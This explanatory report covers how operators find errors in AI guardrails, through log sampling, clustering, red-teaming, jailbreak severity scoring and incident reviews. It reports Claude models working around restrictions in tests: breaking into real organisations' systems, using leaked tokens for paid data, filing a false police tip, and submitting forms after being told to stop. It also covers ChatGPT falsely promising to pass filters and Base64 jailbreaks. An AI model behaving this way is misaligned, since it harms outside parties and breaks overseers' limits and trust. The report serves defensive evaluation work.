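
Other patterns span multiple accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic looked for coordinated abuse with a system that groups conversations by meaning. In one large group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw the model into sexual role-play.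 Anthropic generally does not ban people for one violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Several of the schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

A guardrail that judges each request separately could not have caught the keyword scheme at any threshold. The right fix in such cases is an account-level rule. Retraining the classifier to block requests for search keywords would only have produced false positives.

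### Why a log is not a label

OpenAI tells customers that a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that anyone broke a rule. Likewise, an entry of "blocked" or "allowed" in any guardrail log records the guardrail's decision without showing whether it was correct.

Training a new classifier on the uncorrected log will therefore teach it the old one's mistakes. In the running example, the 10,940 blocked requests would be labeled "harmful" even though 9,990 of them are harmless, and the "harmless" examples would include all 50 harmful requests that the guardrail missed. Testing the new classifier against the same log would not reveal these mistakes, because a perfect copy of the old guardrail would match every record and appear 100% accurate.

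IBM's team had annotators check the flags, which can identify false alarms, but annotators who read only flagged text can't find what the detector missed.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which is also the title of a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. The records lack this outcome for everyone who was detained, so a program trained on those records learns only about the kind of people judges release. Similarly, with a guardrail, the correct answer is known only for requests that someone examined, usually because the guardrail flagged them or a user complained.

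Guardrail operators can have someone read a random sample of the requests that the guardrail has already let through. This costs money and sacrifices some privacy, but it adds no new danger. Operators have an advantage over courts here, because a judge can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do.

Picking requests for review at random matters because it keeps hidden information from influencing which ones are reviewed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the case in which the decision-maker has information that never enters the record. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in ways that only the judge saw, so the outcomes of released defendants are a poor guide to those of detained ones. User complaints have the same weakness, because the user knows the purpose of the request and the log does not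 contain it.

### Reviewing what the guardrail let through

Random sampling is unbiased but slow. In the running example, 50 of the 989,060 requests that passed were misses, or about one in 20,000. A random sample of 10,000 will contain 0.5 misses on average, and about 60% of such samples will contain none. Reviewers would have to read about 58,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding even one miss.

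A sample with no misses also leaves recall uncertain. If reviewers find no misses in 10,000 requests, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, all the traffic that passed could contain up to 297 misses. The guardrail caught 950 harmful requests, so its recall could be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold. The table divides the allowed traffic into three bands. The split of the 50 misses among the bands is invented for illustration, since a real operator would not know it.

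| Score | Requests that passed | Misses among them | Share reviewed | Requests reviewed | Misses found, on average | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 up to the threshold | 9,060 | 30 | 1 in 2 | 4,530 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 80,000 | 15 | 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 5 | 1 in 600 | 1,500 | 0.008 | 600 |
| Total | 989,060 | 50 | | 10,030 | 15.8 | |

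For almost the same amount of reading, reviewers find about 16 misses instead of 0.5. These give engineers something to train on, but they no longer represent the traffic. An operator who took the raw rate, 15.8 in 10,030, and applied it to everything that passed would estimate 1,554 misses, about 31 times too many. The correction is to weight each miss by how unlikely it was to be reviewed:

estimated misses = sum, over all misses found, of 1 / (chance that the request was reviewed)

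Each miss found in the top band counts as 2, because reviewers read half of that band, and each miss found in the bottom band counts as 600. The estimate averages 15 × 2 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.0083 × 600, or about 50.

The average hides a problem with the bottom band. Only about one review in 120 would include one of the band's five misses, and the estimate would then jump by 600. Every other review would leave all five out. The method is therefore good at counting near-misses but poor at counting requests that the classifier confidently got wrong. Those requests are often the most important, because a good jailbreak is meant to make a dangerous request look innocent.

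If nobody reviews the lowest-scoring requests, weighting the other reviews cannot make up for the gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case has some chance of entering the labelled sample. This assumption often fails where human experts make the decisions, because cases that all experts find easy may never receive the decision that would reveal the outcome. A guardrail operator can make the assumption true by always reviewing at least a few of the lowest-scoring requests.

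Reviewers also make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when misses are this rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless requests harmful, they will report about 100 false misses alongside the 16 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore confirm every reported miss before it enters a training set or an estimate.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested trained analysts on a task similar to reviewing chatbot requests. The 12 analysts worked at a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, and were shown six real alarms from their own workplace. They judged correctly in 83% of cases whether an alarm was true or false, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain an alarm correctly.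 The study covers one centre and a handful of alarms chosen to vary in difficulty, so the percentages may not hold for people who review chatbot requests. The results are still a reason for caution when engineers turn reviewers' comments into policy, because a reviewer who correctly identifies a mistaken block may give the wrong reason for it.

### Four ways to look for unknown failures

Sampling by score uses the guardrail's own score to choose which log entries people review. Developers have tried at least four other methods, each using a different signal.

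**Grouping similar conversations.** Clio, the system that found the coordinated accounts, first uses a language model to describe each conversation, for example by its topic. It turns the descriptions into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and groups nearby vectors with a standard algorithm called k-means. A model then gives each group a title and summary, so staff can browse thousands of groups without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio identified the right topic for 94%. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

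To look for classifier errors, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of real conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the disagreements were more useful for finding errors. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because requests containing personal details resembled attempts to track someone. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networks, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons.

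The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Some conversations in each group may have been within the rules, so these percentages don't measure recall. A missed flag also doesn't mean the model complied, since it may have refused on its own.

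The comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct, so it can't reveal an error that the model and the classifiers share. A larger problem is that it can miss rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If the 50 misses in the running example came from 50 people with unrelated aims, they would be scattered among large groups of harmless conversations and barely affect the averages.

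An out-of-distribution detector flags text that differs from what a classifier saw in training, whatever its topic. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this might help. LlamaGuard-8B, an existing guardrail, caught 72% of a set of harmful prompts in plain English but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

AdaptiveGuard represents each prompt x as a vector f(x) and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

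distance to class c = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average vector of class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. The system flags a prompt if the smaller of its two distances is larger than that of 99% of the training prompts.

The team tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts, made with ten known methods, and 954 plainly worded prompts. It detected 992 of the jailbreaks, or 94.5%. The reported precision of 96.8% implies it also flagged about 33 of the plain prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, it would flag about 35,000 of the million requests in the running example, more than three times as many as the guardrail blocks.

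Real traffic would probably be harder still. The team trained the detector on prompts of under 100 characters, to match the questions that customers of an Australian toll-road company typically ask, and did not test it on harmless text that looks odd. A general chatbot also receives computer code, legal contracts and messages in many languages, all of which differ from short English questions. Such text could also cause problems when the system retrains itself on the prompts it has flagged. In the experiment, it retrained only on real jailbreaks. In live use, someone would have to check the flagged prompts first, or the system might learn to block harmless text because it is unfamiliar. The detector also misses dangerous requests written in ordinary prose, because they don't look unusual.

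Lattice, a system built by Broadhurst and colleagues, runs a set of specialised guardrails and one general safety check on each conversation. If only the general check flags the conversation, the system treats it as a possible gap in the guardrails. It then generates variations on the conversation to probe the gap and rewrites the guardrails to close it. In a test on 100 conversations about ethics, Lattice found 8 gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 updates. Its F1 score rose from 86% to 93%.

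An operator would probably see a smaller gain, because the published procedure scores the updated guardrails on the same 100 conversations that guided the updates. The procedure also keeps the updates only if F1 has improved, and calculating F1 requires correct labels, which live traffic lacks. Broadhurst and colleagues had labels because their conversations came from a dataset that people had already labelled.

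Disagreement between classifiers is still an efficient way to choose which requests to review. If a second classifier caught half of the 50 misses and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless requests that passed, it would flag about 9,900 requests, including 25 misses. A random sample of the same size would contain about 0.5 misses on average.

That calculation depends on the second classifier catching things the first one misses. Lattice uses GPT-4o-mini for every task, including both checks and the attacks that test them. Two checks on the same model probably share some weaknesses, and a request that gets past both produces no disagreement. An operator would do better to use a second classifier from a different developer or with different training data.

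*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The post does not give the underlying rates, so the doubling could be from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%.

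Some failures would have been hard to find any other way. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows without a warning or a backup. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it and reported that everything was gone. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, and the user grew frustrated when they didn't. The user wasn't trying to violate OpenAI's usage policy, so the fault was ChatGPT's false promises.

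On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than OpenAI's earlier o3, which was more accurate than the older o1.

This method mostly finds poor behaviour by the model rather than guardrail errors. It could help find false positives, because users who are wrongly blocked often show annoyance. It is much weaker at finding misses, for the same reason that user reports are. Sheahan gives one exception, in which a user asked for help writing a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common form of romance scam. The models flagged the conversation because the message itself described distress, and Sheahan calls the detection fortunate.

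All four methods could miss a lone attacker who writes fluent English, fools both classifiers and is pleased with the answer. Someone would probably have to try that attacker's technique deliberately to find it.

### When there are too many alerts

All these methods give people more items to read, and their usefulness is usually limited by how much people can read. The best evidence on what happens when there is too much to read comes from security operations centres, where analysts have worked with noisy detection systems for decades.

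Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. When the interviewers asked what "false" meant, they found that most such alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. One company sold a product called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it also detected real attacks.

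The same distinction applies to guardrails. When a penetration tester working with a client's permission sets off a guardrail, the alert is a benign trigger. It calls for a rule about verified testers, because retraining the classifier to allow such requests would weaken it against real attackers. If a log has only one code for "false positive", engineers can't tell whether a case needs a rule or retraining.

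Interviews can't establish how common each type of alert is, but Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured this in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of 115 million alerts that an American supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine, though from 2020 it handled some alerts automatically. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% related to successful attacks. Of 11 successful attacks in the period, 4 could not be detected from these alerts.

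Overload can cause a security team to miss an attack even when detection works. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool had spotted the malware and analysts in Bangalore had passed on the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis did not act.

One measure of overload is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the uninvestigated rate. If a guardrail team can review 2,000 of the 10,940 blocks in the running example, its uninvestigated rate is 82%. The choice of which blocks to review matters as much as the rate. Starting with the highest scores could create a new selective labels problem, because reviewers would mostly confirm that the guardrail was right and might never reach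 the doubtful blocks near the threshold, where the errors are likely to be.

Teams also reduce alerts by adding exclusions, which stop a rule from firing in particular circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique, which suggests that nobody was reviewing them according to risk.

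Many of the exclusions are easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that depend on a file's name or location just by choosing the right filename. A guardrail exception for any prompt that mentions an "authorised penetration test" could be exploited in the same way, since anyone can type those words. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran don't fault the individual decisions, which were mostly sensible responses to a noisy rule. Adding an exclusion is part of someone's job when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it later. A guardrail operator could give each exception an owner and an expiry date, and log every request that passes because of it.

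Automated monitors can do some of the log review. OpenAI reported in 2026 that an automated monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees escalated on their own, as well as problems they had not escalated.

### Traffic that nobody can review

Some requests are never available for review. Business customers can arrange for a provider not to store their data, which OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's alerts to these customers may not include a reason, so the customer has to work out what happened from its own records. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio covered some business traffic but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's search for unhappy users covered only people whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models.

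OpenAI partly makes up for the missing history by acting sooner. On its cybersecurity models, it blocks individual suspicious requests from zero-retention customers, in addition to the access limits that apply to everyone. These customers may therefore be blocked more often than others, while leaving OpenAI less evidence about which blocks were wrong.

If zero-retention customers send 200,000 of the million requests in the running example, even a random review describes only the other 800,000. Weighting can't correct for this, because the excluded requests had no chance of review. They may also differ from the rest, since organisations that ask for zero retention may well do more sensitive work. The provider should state that its error estimates apply only to retained traffic. A customer that keeps its own logs could review a sample itself and share the counts without sharing the text.

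Privacy rules can also hide misuse in stored data. Clio normally discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so that its summaries can't expose an individual. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example cut-off. Rare and serious misuse is likely to fall below the minimum. Anthropic therefore switches it off for safety investigations and lets staff trace results back to accounts, but only a small number of authorised people can see those results.

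## What do security teams learn from testing and incident reviews?

A skilled attacker who gets a harmful answer won't report it and may leave nothing unusual in the logs. Security teams look for the weaknesses such an attacker would use. They attack the guardrail themselves, pay outsiders to attack it, study what real attackers do, and examine failures after they happen. Their findings usually include an explanation of the problem and a way to reproduce it, but rarely show how often it occurs.

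### Who finds what

Internal red-teamers work for the company that runs the guardrail, so they can test it before release and see which check let an attack through. They can give engineers the prompts that succeeded, the guardrail version they tested, and similar prompts that it blocked. Comparing the successful and blocked prompts shows what changes the classifier's decision, something a single successful prompt can't show.

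Government testers can work in much the same way if a company gives them access. In June 2026 Anthropic promised US government partners access to some new models and their safeguards for testing before release. The amount of access testers have affects how to interpret their results. The UK testers who broke OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards had inside information, so a criminal would probably need longer to do the same.

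Outside researchers usually see only what an attacker would see, so their reports contain a prompt and a result, and the company has to work out which check failed. But the reports also give the company ideas that its own staff might not have had. Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies.

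Outsiders also need to know what counts as a failure. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of normal security testing. Anthropic intended the classifiers to block both. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and Anthropic expected to block many of these as part of its safety margin. Benign uses include debugging and analysing logs, and any block on them is probably a mistake. A researcher can tell from this list that getting the model to write ransomware is a serious finding, while getting it to scan a public server is a minor one.

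Threat intelligence is research into what attackers are doing or are likely to try. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of real misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic saw more risk in attackers using AI throughout an operation than in AI writing exploits, which many commentators worry about. Using AI throughout lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A guardrail team could check whether its training examples cover the more routine stages of an attack, such as sorting through stolen files.

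Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco turns such research into filter updates. Every night, its system collects the past day's research papers, security blog posts and vulnerability reports. It gives each item a priority score between 0 and 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the models it affects, S the credibility of the source, and E the ease of implementation, which includes whether analysts could write a detection rule for the technique. A technique that scores 5 for T and 4 for both M and E has a priority of 4.67 if its source scores 5 for credibility, but only 3.33 if the source scores 1. Cisco gives preprints a lower credibility score because nobody has peer-reviewed them and some of the attacks are theoretical. This saves analysts time, but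 it could delay work on a real attack that first appears in a preprint.

Analysts review the items that score above a cut-off. If the attack follows a recognisable pattern, they write a rule in YARA, a pattern-matching tool that security teams developed to identify malware. They test the rule on a large collection of prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate ones. A separate program applies the new technique to a stock of harmful requests to produce training examples for the next classifier, so the team doesn't have to wait for real attacks to supply them. The people who tune the guardrail can use the narrow rule immediately and the training examples for a broader fix later.

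Incident reviews begin with something that has already gone wrong. They can reveal causes outside the guardrail that other security work may never examine, such as a badly configured test or an unclear instruction.

### Why a single finding is usually reliable

A good security finding lets an engineer reproduce the failure, whereas a complaint leaves them to guess what happened. The engineer can then switch off one check at a time to find the cause, and rerun the attack after the fix. A reproduced jailbreak is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, even if only one person has found it.

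Automated testing produces less reliable findings unless someone checks them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a red-team study of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The testers used HackAgent, a toolkit in which one language model attacks another and the software scores the replies. They applied four families of attack to 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, generating hundreds of thousands of attempts. They then had every apparent success independently judged again.

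The second judgement matters because real successes are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 300,000 attempts succeed. If the automatic scorer recognises all of them but also wrongly counts 1% of the 299,000 failures as successes, it will report 3,990 successes, of which about a quarter are real. The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail when few of the inputs it checks are harmful.

A successful jailbreak may pose little risk. The model may produce an attack plan that sounds alarming but doesn't work, or one that anyone could have obtained elsewhere. Bounty hunters also have a reason to present their findings as serious. Security teams can help gauge a finding's severity by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic did this after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

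### Why success in a test is not a frequency

Red-teamers keep trying until they find failures or run out of time, so their success rate depends heavily on how many attempts they make. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and the tester makes one attempt at each harmful goal, it succeeds on 1% of the goals. With 50 independent attempts at each goal, it succeeds on about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) against the same guardrail. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

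To estimate how much harm a technique does in live traffic, an operator also needs to know how many people use it:

misses caused by a technique = harmful requests × share that use the technique × its success rate

In the running example, 1,000 of the million requests are harmful and the guardrail misses 50 of them. Suppose testers find a technique that gets past the guardrail 80% of the time. If 5% of the harmful requests use it, it accounts for 40 of the 50 misses, and fixing it would prevent more misses than any other fix. If nobody uses it yet, it accounts for none. The testers would measure the same 80% in both cases, so their result alone doesn't show how many misses the technique causes.

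Results from Anthropic's classifiers show that even two tests of similar systems are hard to compare. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at a little under half the older design's rate per query, but they found only 15 across both designs. If both designs had the same underlying rate and the findings were independent, the newer design would still account for two or fewer of the 15 in about a quarter of such comparisons. The exchange classifier may well be stronger, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that. Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort, because ten from a skilled tester may reveal more than ten thousand from a script.

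Testers found no full universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, but this result has a similar limit. If they found such jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate of one every 570 hours, they would still find none in 1,700 hours about 5% of the time. The test therefore suggests that testers of this skill are unlikely to succeed much more often than once every 570 hours. It doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, and it doesn't measure how many people are trying to find one.

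Incident counts also need a suitable denominator. In several cases in 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that it believed had involved internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and the total rose to four.

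Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a customer's use of Claude would lead to a break-in, because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products. The rates also depend on how incidents are counted, since one incident included four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website. The incidents are good evidence of what can happen under those conditions, but a rate averaged over hundreds of millions of other transcripts doesn't show where the risk was.

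### What security teams tend to overlook

Security work rewards people for finding new attacks. A bounty hunter who submits a known technique may earn nothing, and a researcher can't easily publish one. Real attackers, however, will reuse an old technique as long as it works. A team that only follows new findings could therefore neglect a common technique that its guardrail catches 90% of the time, even though the remaining 10% might let through more attacks than a new technique that few people know.

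Testers also tend to look where they are told to. Cisco's system compares each new item with a list of priority models and techniques, and gives the lowest score to any model or technique not on the list. Staff review the list regularly and can add temporary entries, but an attack gets little attention until it looks important. Similarly, red-teamers who receive a fixed set of forbidden questions can show that the guardrail blocks answers to those questions, but may not discover that the set omits something dangerous.

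Red teams spend most of their effort on severe harm, which is sensible when an error could help someone attack a hospital. They are less likely to report mild but common problems, such as harassment that falls just short of a threat. User reports are a better source for some of these, at least when the person who receives the text did not ask for it.

The largest gap is in reports of false positives. Testers can report that they got past a guardrail, but they may have nowhere to report that it blocks ordinary debugging. Anthropic uses its HackerOne programme to collect jailbreaks, although it separately invites comments on its safeguards by email. If engineers train a classifier only on successful attacks, each new example makes it more likely to block requests. Anthropic's fix for the technique in the Amazon report blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during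 routine coding.

Cisco's analysts are supposed to identify likely false positives and assess how a new rule would affect customers' work before they release it. Red-teamers could also help catch false positives by writing a harmless prompt for each successful attack, with similar wording but a legitimate purpose. If the retrained guardrail blocks both, it may have learned to detect the vocabulary rather than the danger.

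### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Security teams need a way to decide which findings to fix first. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the AI industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria.

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

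Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model write exploits for three common types of website flaw. Weaker public models can handle only the simplest type. The technique needs skilled prompting and many retries, and only one exploit in five works, so an attacker must be able to tell which ones work. The researcher has told only the company. Capability gain has a maximum score of 4, and the example assumes the other criteria use the same range.

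| Criterion | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Goes beyond weaker models, but an attacker has to sort good exploits from bad | 2 |
| Breadth | Works on three types of flaw | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | 1 |
| Discoverability | A trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

The middle scores depend on judgement, and another reviewer might reasonably give capability gain a 1 or a 3. The zero for discoverability is more certain, because the draft gives no points when a trusted reporter keeps a technique secret.

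The total can change even if the model and its guardrail stay the same. If someone publishes the technique with a script that automates the retries, ease of weaponization might rise to 3 and discoverability would rise to 4, for a total of 11. If free security scanners later find and exploit the same flaws, capability gain falls to 0. The draft then stops the scoring and treats the finding as informational, however easy the technique is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that uncovered Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero today.

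The first version of the proposal, from June, only described what would make each criterion score low or high. The July draft adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Under two new rules, scoring ends if the capability gain is zero, and reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it.

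That last rule corrects a weakness in adding up scores. A technique that lets an expert cause severe damage, but works on a single flaw, needs great skill and remains secret, could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. Its total would be lower than that of the invented finding above. Reviewers can raise the level in such a case, and the draft specifically mentions outputs severe enough to require a response by themselves. Because reviewers can't lower a level, errors of judgement at this stage can only make findings look more serious.

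Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers how people who score jailbreaks can learn from three systems that security teams already use to rank ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Anthropic's criteria mostly resemble CVSS. People are more likely to use a jailbreak that is easy to find and weaponize, but the criteria for discoverability and ease of weaponization don't measure whether anyone has used it. No criterion covers the harmless requests that a fix would block, so a team has to weigh those separately. Anthropic called the July version an early draft and asked for criticism.

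### Reviewing an incident

A useful incident review establishes when each event happened, what contributed to it, which safeguard should have acted, whether the case can become a test, and who will make each change. Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026 on unintended actions by Claude on real websites is a good example because most of the causes and fixes lay outside any content filter.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises several cases from Anthropic's evaluations and its own use of its models. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used the flaw to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query data that the public normally has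 to pay for. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In the best-known case, which involved the Philadelphia police, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and Claude submitted a false tip through the page's form.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
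|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days, which is a monitoring problem, and the company took another nine days to tell the police, which is a reporting problem. The police called the combined delay "unacceptable". The two delays need separate fixes, such as better detection for the first and a strict notification rule for the second.

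Developers have little agreed guidance on notifying others about incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said after one of its own incidents that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or deployment. OpenAI was working on a framework. A company can still set its own deadline for notifying outsiders affected by its systems, even if that means notifying them before it fully understands the cause.

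A review should also look for similar cases elsewhere. On July 23, five days after the false tip, Anthropic began searching transcripts for the cybersecurity break-ins and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. The false tip came from an ordinary web task, so a search limited to cybersecurity tests would have missed it. The wider search for break-ins later found a case from January, older than any the first search had found.

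Claude's instructions and its task both contributed to the false tip. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from buying anything, signing in to sites or opening accounts there. They also ruled out destructive submissions and giving personal data, but not submitting forms in general. The task sent Claude to live pages that nobody had chosen and asked it to make up things to do there. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

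It is hard to identify which safeguard should have stopped the tip. Part of the message read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". A real witness might write the same sentence, and might ask a chatbot for help with the wording. The message was harmful because it was false and went to the police, but a classifier could not detect either fact from the sentence alone. A threshold low enough to block it would also block honest witnesses. The only check known to have stopped the tip was on the receiving end, where police found it marked as spam in the site's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

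Anthropic had already built a classifier for agents that misbehave in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes how the classifier flags a model that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Even if this classifier had been running in July, it might well not have flagged the false tip, because Claude was supposed to have internet access and only filled in a public form.

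This helps explain why Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cases had little in common that a filter could recognise. One involved an injection flaw, others involved access tokens or a form, and in several more, models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. All of them required a connection to real websites, so removing that connection prevents such actions in evaluations, including variations nobody has thought of. The suspension does not cover the company's everyday use of its models, where at least one case arose. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 was working for an Anthropic researcher when it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query the agency's database without paying. Because the suspension applied to Anthropic's own tests, it did not block any customer's harmless request, though the company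 had to drop some public evaluations and take others offline.

Anthropic intends to keep the suspension until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. It has added measures that detect and block these actions, and they stopped every reported case in its tests. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since engineers can design a detector to catch cases they already know. A better test would use cases the designers had not seen, along with legitimate form submissions to reveal false alarms.

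Engineers could turn the false tip into such a test by building an offline copy of the page, giving Claude the same vague task, and checking whether it stops before submitting. They could also vary the form, the wording of the instructions and the consequences of a false entry. The test would also need cases where submitting is correct, such as when a user asks an agent to report a broken street light. Otherwise, a model that refused to submit any form would get a perfect score.

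Practice copies also have to be reliable. In another of the October cases, an unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but submitted the real one, because the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted forms several times after being told to stop before the final step, because it expected one more confirmation page. A test that checks only whether the model understood the instruction would miss that kind of error, so tests should also check what the model does when a page behaves unexpectedly.

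The last step is to give each change an owner. The people who write evaluations can prohibit form submissions and remove impossible tasks, since Anthropic found that many of the cases began with one. Infrastructure staff control internet access, and the monitoring team is responsible for noticing an incident within days instead of months. Only the training team can change the model's tendency to work around restrictions, and Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage it. The team that tunes the content filter might have nothing to change.

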